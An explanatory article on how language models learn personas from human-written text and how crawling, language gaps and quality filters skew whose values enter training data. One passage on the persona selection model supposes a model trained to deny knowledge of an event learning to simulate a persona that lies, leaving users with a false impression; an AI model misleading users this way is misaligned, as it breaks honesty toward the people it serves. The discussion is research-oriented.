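# Whose values language models learn from human text, and whether they are benevolent toward humanity

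## How a model comes to imitate people, and what "the typical human" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, which developers train on enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. In learning to predict what people wrote, a model also learns much of what they know, how they phrase things and, to some degree, what they value. Some people hope that an AI with human-like values would be safe for humanity. That depends on which humans it resembles and on whether those humans care about people in general or mainly about their own group.

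### From predicting text to imitating people

Training starts with pretraining. Developers assemble a corpus, which is a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which may be only a piece of a word). The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the author wrote. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 1 in 2, and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. Repeating this process across the whole corpus produces a base model.

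A model trained this way learns to imitate people without being told to, because text is easier to predict if one can tell who is writing. When a forum post opens with "Twenty years of night shifts on this ward and", the most likely continuation depends on whether the writer is proud, exhausted or about to quit. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) was an early paper to argue that, in predicting the next word, models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story that the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing that story sensibly is hard without keeping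 track of what each character knows and wants.

Researchers call a simulated character of this kind a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, as long as their values stay the same.

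Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea as a formula. Write c for the text so far, u for what comes next, and z for the writer's character and state of mind, which the data never record directly. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability a model gives a continuation is an average of how likely each possible writer would be to produce it, weighted by how well that writer fits the text so far. The range of plausible writers is wide after a short, bland opening and narrow after a long life story. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never chooses an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, just as each line of dialogue rules out some characters.

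Base models imitate human writing well, at least in English. Kang and colleagues had models write the next turn in real conversations from Reddit and from two logs of people chatting with AI systems, then scored how closely the models' turns, taken as a set, matched the human ones. On a scale where 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The theory behind this result is that pretraining pulls a model toward the distribution of text in its corpus, which matches how people in general write only if the corpus is representative. Kang and colleagues leave open which populations the corpus over- or underrepresents.

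### How post-training favours one persona

A base model makes an awkward assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers can work around this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". One early prompt began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Developers now also use post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and on ratings or automatic checks of the model's answers, to make the responses they prefer more likely.

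Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explain what post-training does with what they call the persona selection model. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate diverse personas based on the entities in its data, including real humans, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. They describe the Assistant as "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, *The persona selection model*, adds that these refinements take place roughly within the space of personas the model already has. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't claim that these ideas are original; they wanted to name the idea and collect the evidence.

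Some of that evidence comes from inside the models. In a study that Anthropic published, researchers prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each. The characters differed most along a direction with evaluators, consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The Assistant was near the consultants. The researchers also found a very similar direction in base versions of some of the models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. So the models seem to have had this professional type before anyone trained them to be assistants.

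In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They looked for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding one of these early directions to the activity of the finished assistant still pushed its answers toward the trait. Evil emerged early, which they attribute to its being shallow and ubiquitous online, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

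Minder and colleagues describe the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which inherits the values in those fragments whether or not anyone wanted them. As evidence for this view, Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which narrow training changed a model's whole character. But they are mostly explaining results that people already knew about, which is weaker support than predicting them in advance.

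Marks and colleagues say the account may be incomplete, because post-training might give a model goals that belong to no character. The views they describe range from the "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, to the "operating system", a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism for choosing among personas might itself affect what the model says. If developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, for example, it could learn to simulate Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The user would then get a false impression even though no character lied.

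One experiment by Marks and colleagues fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not speak as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas over many such pairs of tasks its base model typically stayed near 50%. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect how the model writes other characters, or perhaps the model as a whole has acquired those preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle which explanation is right. If the theory is incomplete, then knowing exactly which humans a model resembles would still leave some of its behaviour unexplained.

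The other doubt is that much longer post-training could produce behaviour that depends less and less on any persona, since models learn to simulate people during pretraining. Developers scaled post-training up substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say the theory did not seem to them a worse guide at the end of that year. This is only their impression, and they find it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

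In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than the base models they came from, and in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small. This is not direct evidence against persona selection, since a model that behaved exactly like a careful consultant would also be bad at predicting ordinary participants' mistakes. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers respond less to prompts that assign them a persona. This could mean either that the Assistant has become harder to displace or that personas have less influence on such models.

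### Three meanings of "the typical human"

The claim that a model trained on human text imitates "the typical human" is ambiguous, because the phrase can mean the most common kind of person, author or passage, and these differ on the internet.

Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers, of whom 900 never comment, 90 write one comment each, and 10 write thirty each. The 10 heavy commenters are 1% of the readers but write 300 of the 390 comments, or 77%. The typical reader is therefore silent and the typical commenter writes once, but the typical comment comes from a heavy commenter. A model trains on the comments, so the silent readers have no effect on it and each heavy commenter counts as much as thirty occasional ones.

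Suppose further that, on a ten-point scale of warmth toward strangers, the occasional commenters write at 9 and the heavy ones at 2. The average author then scores 8.3 and the average comment 3.6. A model trained on this corpus learns a distribution of personas, not a single warmth of 3.6, which matches no one in the example. The average of that distribution, its most common persona (a 2), and the persona that a prompt calls up can all differ. Suppose a prompt opens with "I don't usually comment, but", a phrase that occasional commenters use in half their comments and heavy ones in one of twenty. The corpus then contains the phrase 45 times from the first group and 15 times from the second, so a good predictor will continue in the voice of an occasional commenter, at 9, three times in four.

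Binz and colleagues included each participant's age, gender, nationality and education in the prompt, where they had them, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of what that individual did. Kang and colleagues would expect this, because a few demographic facts fit a vast number of different people. They say a life story, or a short sample of a person's own dialogue, works much better for getting a base model to imitate a particular speaker.

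The example is invented, but real comment sections can show a similar pattern. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. On average, the most active tenth of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments and the least active half wrote 14.99%. This is less unequal than the earlier figure of 77%, but it leaves out everyone who only reads. Frequent commenters were also significantly more likely to post hostile content, so the average comment was more hostile than what the average commenter wrote.

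The imbalance also appears to persist over time. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) found stable inequality on X, YouTube and Gab, although its clearest results concern the attention that posts receive, and posting itself was sometimes more even. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, paying people $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment increased participation but only moderately reduced the dominance of the most active users.

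### From humanity to the assistant

Frequent posting is one of several reasons a model may not reflect humanity as a whole. Only some people are online, only some of them write, crawlers fetch only some pages, developers keep only some of those, and post-training then changes the model further. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. It misses private messages, emails and family group chats, where a lot of everyday kindness presumably takes place. Developers then use automatic classifiers, called quality filters, to decide which crawled pages enter the corpus, so the corpus reflects somebody's idea of good text.

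The effects multiply. Leaving aside text that others put online for them, a group's share of the corpus is proportional to

people × share online × share who write × text per writer × share crawled × share kept

If two groups are the same size and one has twice the other's rate at each of the five later steps, that group supplies 32 times as much text. Psychologists have mostly studied societies they call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and people in those societies probably have an advantage at several of these steps.

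Post-training instead changes the relative weights of personas that the model has already learned. It can move the Assistant well away from the most common kind of passage, toward the consultant and the coach. The result depends on the people who write the example dialogues, rate the answers and set the rules. Kang and colleagues note that the norms these designers adopt may not represent the people who use the system.

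Each link in the chain also carries only words. Kang and colleagues point out that text does not directly record what its writers did, only what they say they did or intend to do, and people often fail to do what they intend.

### Kindness to whom

Behaviour is prosocial if it benefits others and requires some personal sacrifice. Universalism is concern for all people alike, including strangers and foreigners. Parochialism is favouring members of one's own group over outsiders, either in concern or in cooperation. A person can be both prosocial and parochial, like a soldier who dies for his platoon or a villager who feeds any neighbour but turns refugees away.

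Kindness to one's own group does not establish benevolence toward humanity. One person might give half her money to anyone in need, while another gives half to compatriots and nothing to foreigners. Someone who saw them only among compatriots could not tell them apart. But a country of 80 million people holds only about 1% of the world's 8 billion, so a model that perfectly imitated the second person would be generous to about one human in a hundred. Even without hating everyone else, it could be dangerous to them if it were willing to help its own group in ways that harmed them.

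## Whose writing enters the training data

People must be online to write anything that a crawler will find. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), estimates that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, used the internet in 2025, and that 2.2 billion did not. Access depends heavily on wealth. *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that 23% of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 94% in high-income ones. Usage also varies among people who are online. CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* reports that mobile data usage is nearly eight times higher in wealthy countries than in poorer ones. Much of that data is presumably video, but people who pay for every megabyte also have less reason to keep a blog.

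### Countries and languages

The gap in web pages is much wider than the gap in access. Common Crawl publishes each continent's share of its pages, based on the endings of web addresses. In early 2026, European endings such as .de and .fr accounted for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%. About 9% of the world's people live in Europe and 19% in Africa, so Europe had roughly a hundred times as many pages per person as Africa.

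This comparison is seriously incomplete because 45% of pages have .com or .net addresses and could come from anywhere. American sites mostly use .com, which is why North American endings account for only 1.6% of pages. Many African newspapers and bloggers use it too, so the true gap may be smaller than a hundredfold. But for Africa's share of pages to match its share of the world's population, Africans would have to produce about two-fifths of all .com and .net pages, which is hard to believe.

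Languages are also unevenly represented. Stefan Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) describes the majority of Common Crawl as English, though the share is a little under half in Common Crawl's own counts from around that time. About 1.5 billion people, a little under a fifth of humanity, speak English, and only about 400 million of them learned it as their first language.

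It is less clear whether this skew comes from the web or from the crawler. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026, down from 63.6% at the start of 2022. By that count, English's share of Common Crawl roughly matches its share of the web. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, from April 2026, puts English at only about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. If OBDILCI is right, the share of web pages in English is about the same as the share of people who speak it, and most of English's overrepresentation in Common Crawl comes from how the crawler selects pages. The estimates differ partly because of how they count multilingual sites. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, and such a site can be counted once, as English, or once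 for each language. Some of OBDILCI's figures also come from modelling.

The shortage is severe for smaller languages by any measure. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* compares each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl, as published by Common Crawl, with estimates of speaker numbers. The page is machine-generated and unaudited, so its comparisons are reliable only to an order of magnitude at best. It lists Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, at 0.0127% of Common Crawl's pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, at 0.0046%. Gujarati speakers make up about 0.8% of humanity, so their language would need about sixty times as many pages to match that share. The total of 1.7 billion people is less reliable because Keenable's table has speaker counts for only seven of the 122 languages concerned.

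People whose language has few pages may still have written many pages in other languages. Many Gujaratis, for example, write in English or Hindi. But they may well write different things in English for a different audience than they write to their neighbours.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Baack reports that Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 model that led to ChatGPT. The archive is only a small sample of the web. Its April 2026 release holds 2.19 billion pages from 35.4 million registered domains, but the project's database already listed 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and its staff don't claim to know how large the web is.

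Since 2017, the choice of pages has rested mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality. For a web domain v, it is

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

where the sum runs over all other domains u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that a reader must follow to get from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, one that is two steps away adds 1/2, and one with no path to v adds nothing. Suppose 1,000 domains link to a university and another 10,000 are two steps away. Counting only those two steps, the university scores 6,000. A village newsletter with three direct links and 60 domains two steps away scores 33.

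A domain with a high score is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The system then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while, and works down the list until it reaches a monthly quota. The project's director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would be lower in quality because it would reach lower-ranked pages and pick up more junk. Small sites such as a village newsletter therefore compete with universities for a place, and the links that decide the outcome come from people who run websites. Baack concludes that the method makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included.

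The crawler's location adds to the bias. Its machines are in the United States, and many multilingual sites serve English by default to visitors from there.

Common Crawl's staff want a broader sample. Skrenta (2026), the project's executive director, writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should represent the languages, communities and cultures of the open web. An older Common Crawl notice lists 3 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages among the starting points of a crawl. Volunteers also suggest sites, and Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 non-English addresses by September 2025. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the volunteers' contribution is still tiny beside an archive of two billion pages. Even a perfect sample of the open web would leave out the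 2.2 billion people who are offline.

It would also leave out private messages and much of social media. A crawler has no account, so it cannot collect posts that a site shows only to logged-in users or to the author's friends. Many sites also publish a robots.txt file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. Baack says that Common Crawl follows these files, and that Facebook and other big social media platforms were blocking Common Crawl long before the current dispute over AI training. More recently, the New York Times and a growing number of other rights holders have blocked it too.

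Some personal writing does enter the data. Sites that host blogs and other user-written content top the list of domains in Hugging Face's count of the April 2026 crawl, partly because the count treats all Blogger blogs as one domain.

### How a quality filter works

Developers clean this archive before training on it, because it contains menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. Baack describes the usual steps.

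The developer first sorts pages by language, often keeping only English, but this sorting is unreliable. Common Crawl (2026) tested eight popular language detectors on real web text in 109 language varieties, and the best scored only 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed pages and false matches. A misidentified page may end up in the wrong corpus or in none.

Developers then filter the text with simple rules. They may keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark, for example, or drop any page that contains a word from a list. Google filtered its C4 corpus with a crowdsourced list of obscene words aimed at pornography, but this also removed innocuous pages by gay and transgender people.

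The quality filter itself usually needs a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, that somebody considers good. The developer trains a classifier to tell reference texts from ordinary crawled pages. It then gives every page x a score s(x), which is roughly its estimate of the probability that x came from the reference collection, and the developer keeps the page if

s(x) > t

for some threshold t. Nothing in this procedure measures truth, kindness or usefulness. The threshold can be quite arbitrary, too. The developers of Pile-CC, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, set theirs to get a corpus of the size they needed.

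A classifier of this kind is given no information about the author, but wording can reveal a lot. A nurse who writes "run it under the tap, love, and don't let your auntie put butter on it" gives the same advice as an encyclopedia article on burns, but her page looks much less like Wikipedia. If people in one region or class write like her more often, the filter will remove more of their pages without anyone intending it.

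The choice of reference collection therefore gives some people influence over text they never wrote. Pile-CC's reference was the set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and include many members of toxic communities. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. It also cites surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. These figures are old, and the Reddit survey counts users, most of whom may write little. But they describe roughly the period when developers collected much of the reference text for GPT-3 and its successors.

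Two studies examined whose writing such filters keep. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), tested the type of filter used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. These articles suited the test because they are all of one genre and each comes from a known school in a known place. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other measures of good writing, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

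Lucy and colleagues, in *AboutMe* (2024), collected 10.3 million passages in which website creators describe themselves, and extracted the creators' interests, social roles and locations. They then applied ten filters to the sites. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic, favouring people with certain interests. Some language detectors failed to recognise English from certain parts of the world, so people who write in English there can be left out of the training data even after their sites are crawled.

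Both studies tested filters that developers have since partly replaced. A newer one, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value. According to Common Crawl's account of a study presented in July 2026, rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia changes the filter's decision on about 7% of them. The effect is modest, but it fits the example of the nurse, since only the style changed. Another study found that neural quality filters tend to rank questions from AI benchmarks in their top percentiles. Neither result shows whose pages the filters remove, so the 2022 and 2024 studies remain the more direct evidence about authors.

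### Cultural content from pretraining to post-training

Some people's writing also gains weight over others' after filtering. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, followed cultural content through the later stages of training. They used Command A, a model made by their own company, Cohere, to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. A separate program identified each sample's language, and Command A recorded its subject, its task, any place it concerned, and whether it had cultural content. Cultural content could be a fact about a festival, a social or political attitude, a norm of behaviour, a stereotype, or just a reference to local food or currency.

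| Dataset | Use | Samples tagged | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning from ratings | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI systems | 2.91 million | 23.9% |
| Aya | Fine-tuning, written by volunteers in many languages | 134,000 | 68.0% |
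| PRISM | Ratings by an international group | 8,010 | 50.3% |

Sahu and colleagues call this narrowing a funnel and describe the decline as consistent from one stage to the next, but in their totals the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. This is because mathematics makes up 42% of Dolci's tagged prompts and only 4% of UltraFeedback's. UltraFeedback has the lower share within seven of the eleven subject areas, including the humanities and the social sciences.

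They attribute much of the decline to this turn toward mathematics, code and science, but their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own rate of cultural content within each subject, about 26% of its prompts would be cultural, which is twice the actual share but still far below 65%. In the humanities alone, the share falls from 88% to 49%.

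Some of the remaining difference may come from the method. The tagger processed whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's side of the post-training data. A web page of several hundred words is much more likely to mention a holiday or a currency than a one-line question. Sahu and colleagues also assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a prompt without cultural content can get one too. Someone in Lagos will answer "What should I cook for twelve people?" differently from someone in Lyon. The decline in cultural content is probably real, since a drop from 65% to under 1% is too large to be mostly an artefact, but its exact size means little.

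The tags are also rough. Three human annotators agreed only weakly about cultural content. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Agreement about places was much higher.

Most of the cultural content that the tagger found consists of facts or general references, not attitudes or norms. A question about the Baisakh Purnima festival may help a model learn about Nepal, but it contains little about how people there think they should treat strangers. The fraction relevant to whose values a model learns is therefore smaller than the percentages in the table.

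Adding more languages does not solve the problem. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the number of places mentioned kept rising, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off. Direct translation adds even less cultural content, because a word problem about baseball is still about baseball after it is translated into Swahili. Who wrote the data matters more than the number of languages. Aya's volunteers wrote their own prompts, and 68% of these have cultural content, a slightly higher share than in the pretraining data.

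Within a language, too, a few countries account for much of the cultural content. Spain makes up 31.5% of the located cultural samples in Spanish and Mexico 13.5%, though Mexico has more than twice as many people. In English, the United States leads with 18.1%, followed by India with 8.3% and the United Kingdom with 4.5%.

Sahu and colleagues also tried to restore some of the culture. They took a small multilingual model that had already been fine-tuned and trained it further on only the cultural part of a dataset. Its score on a test of social norms rose by just 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5. Fine-tuning a base model on the whole dataset, with the tags written into it, worked better. Compared with the same training without tags, this raised the score on social norms by 8 points and on a test of stereotyping by 6, but lowered the score on everyday cultural knowledge by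 1. The model had seen the same examples in both cases, which suggests that some cultural knowledge is present in the data but hard for a model to use.

### Why India comes first

India is the most frequent place in the culturally tagged data in both CulturaX and Dolci. This suggests that the corpora are not simply American, but it does not show that Indians wrote most of the text.

Sampling may explain part of India's high rank in CulturaX, although Sahu and colleagues do not say so. They took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language. India has many large languages, and ten of them would together equal the English sample. Each language with 10,000 documents makes up about 1.2% of what they tagged, roughly ninety times the share that Keenable gives for Gujarati in Common Crawl. If a model were trained on the full corpus, these languages would make up far less of its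 training text. Sampling by language can't explain the result for Dolci, which they sampled uniformly, or India's second place in the English part of CulturaX, where language quotas play no role.

The tag also records the place a text is about, regardless of who wrote it or where they live. A British tourist's account of Kerala counts as India, and so does an American news report on an Indian election. Sometimes the connection to the place is even weaker. One prompt quoted in the paper asks for the title of a fantasy chapter, about a knight and a "Crescent King", in Brazilian Portuguese, and the tagger marked it as cultural and placed it in Brazil. The tagger marked nearly 95% of all translation tasks as cultural, so a dataset with many requests to translate into a country's languages can seem to contain a lot of that country's culture.

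Many Indians may be nearly absent from the corpus despite India's rank. Common Crawl's report from the same 2026 conference mentions a study of languages of Northeast India that hardly appear in web-scale training data. CulturaX's fifty most frequent places also include only one country each from Africa, South America and North America.

Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that language and geography are not substitutes for culture. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that fixed categories such as nationality or religion are also poor stand-ins, because culture is something people continually enact in their daily lives. An Indian engineer's blog in English and a Gujarati farmer's voice message to his brother may express quite different attitudes to outsiders, and only the blog is likely to reach a training corpus.

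### Closed corpora

These audits all describe data that outsiders can inspect, but the companies that make the most widely used models do not publish their training mixtures. Baack notes that leading companies increasingly withhold this information for "competitive reasons", and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, which may not collect pages the way Common Crawl does. A company could also train on posts from its own social network that outside crawlers cannot reach, or pay to license newspapers that block other crawlers.

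Closed corpora might therefore be broader or narrower than the open ones. They share some of the same limits, since no crawler can collect what people offline never wrote. LLMSurgeon, one of the 2026 studies that Common Crawl describes, presents a method for estimating the mixture of domains in a model's secret pretraining data from its output alone. Even a perfect estimate of that mixture would not identify the people who wrote the text.

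## How much of the training data is conflict, fiction and extreme online speech

Researchers have sorted several open corpora by kind of writing, and most of the text is more ordinary than quarrels and invented stories. A common worry is that models learn about people mainly from such material, and so imitate humans who are nastier and more melodramatic than real ones.

### What a web corpus contains

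Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *Organize the Web*. They took 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and removed junk and duplicates, which left 200 billion. They labeled every page with one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or product page. A short story about a murder trial, for example, has crime and law as its topic and creative writing as its format.

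Wettig and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 models label about a million sample pages, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce their labels, because labeling every page with a large model would have cost too much. On pages where the largest Llama model was confident, the classifier assigned the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. These figures measure agreement between two models, and they exclude the roughly one-fifth of pages where the large model was not confident about the format. The smallest shares in the table are therefore the least certain.

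| Kind of text | Cleaned web corpus | After the DCLM-fasttext filter | After the FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: personal blog | 22.9% | 26.0% | 16.2% |
| Format: product page | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Format: news article | 9.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Format: comment section | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Format: knowledge article | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
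| Format: creative writing | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Topic: politics | 7.9% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Topic: social life | 4.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Comment sections (including discussion forums such as Reddit) and creative writing (stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics) together make up about a tenth of the cleaned corpus. Many of the comments are about subjects like knitting or car repairs. Blogs are a much bigger category, but the label only means that an individual is describing experiences or opinions, whether in a furious rant or a diary about an allotment. These shares therefore don't measure how much of the text is hostile.

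Text from businesses and other organisations (product pages, press releases, "about us" pages, customer support and spam) makes up 19.6% of the corpus, ten times the share of creative writing. Such text can make people look better than they are, since a company will say it cares about its customers whether or not it does.

In an earlier study, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA found similar results. They classified pages from more than 90 releases of Common Crawl, up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, and conversations were rare. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Wettig and colleagues, who counted tokens instead of documents and used different categories.

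### How filters change the mix

Quality filters can change these proportions a lot. Wettig and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, which filters for educational value, with DCLM-fasttext, whose reference collection consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. They used each filter to pick the highest-scoring 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

According to the table, DCLM-fasttext keeps about 43% of the creative writing and under 4% of the product pages, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 10% of the creative writing. DCLM-fasttext also keeps 22% of the comment sections, compared with 8% for FineWeb-Edu. One likely reason DCLM-fasttext keeps more fiction is that it selects chatbot-like text, and people often ask chatbots for stories. Its reference collection also includes explanations from a Reddit forum, which may be why it keeps more comments.

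A model trained on text filtered by FineWeb-Edu would get fewer arguments from comment sections, but also much less writing about loved ones. The filter cuts the share of Wettig and colleagues' social life category, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, from 4.8% to 1.3%. The share of politics rises slightly.

Developers can also set the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mixture of topics raised science and technology from 4.1% to 25.5%, and the predicted mixture of formats cut creative writing to 0.3%. They warn that these predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. Still, a developer using this method could nearly eliminate fiction from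 a corpus to raise test scores, without considering how fiction affects a model's values.

### Books that web counts miss

Percentages of web pages don't count the books that developers add from other sources. Companies rarely describe these books, but two American copyright cases revealed some details. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote in his order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The company had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It trained models on selections from this library. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his order in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta had taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models.

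By a rough calculation, adding all seven million books to a corpus the size of Llama 3's could more than double the amount of fiction in it, but fiction would still make up only about 4% of the total. Meta said that it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If 1.9% of a corpus that size were creative writing, that would be 285 billion tokens. A book of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens, so seven million books would add about 700 billion tokens. If half of the books were fiction, that would include 350 billion tokens of fiction.

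The true figure could be lower, because many of the seven million copies were duplicates and the company used only selections, or higher, because developers can train a model on the same book several times. The datasets that Parmar and colleagues used in their experiments included 35 billion tokens of books and 889 billion tokens of English web pages, which is at least consistent with a small share.

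### How much of the text contains conflict

The format of a page is a poor guide to how much conflict it contains, since a news article can cover a war or a local festival. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured conflict directly. They scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features of narrative, and named the resulting dataset NarraDolma.

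One of these features is how central conflict is to a passage, on a scale from 1 to 5. A passage scores 1 if it contains no opposition or tension, and 5 if conflict dominates it throughout. In the instructions for the models that labelled passages, an example of a 3 is two people who disagree about a route and then barely talk for an hour. Johnson and colleagues labelled 400 passages by hand, used a language model to label 25,000 more, and trained a small classifier on those. Its agreement with the human labels for conflict was 0.72 out of 1, close to the 0.77 between human annotators.

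Conflict scores clustered near 1 across the sample. They were higher in Reddit posts and in books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and low in Wikipedia. Among topics, crime and law scored high. Conflict here includes much besides hostility, such as a struggle with one's conscience, the weather or a broken printer, so passages in which people are cruel to each other must be rarer than the scores suggest.

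Johnson and colleagues warn that their sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so its absolute figures do not carry over to Dolma. They drew three-quarters of the passages from text that an earlier classifier had judged more likely than not to be narrative, and they left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. Both choices probably raised the average for conflict, because non-narrative text such as user manuals contains little of it. They also balanced the web passages by topic, which could have raised or lowered the average.

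A corpus with a low average score can still contain a great deal of conflict. If 95% of passages scored 1 and 5% scored 5, the average would be only 1.2. In a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, that 5% would be 150 billion tokens, as much text as 1.5 million novels. A model trained on it would have ample material for learning how people threaten and humiliate each other. The low average is relevant to how often the model would produce such text if it wrote passages at random.

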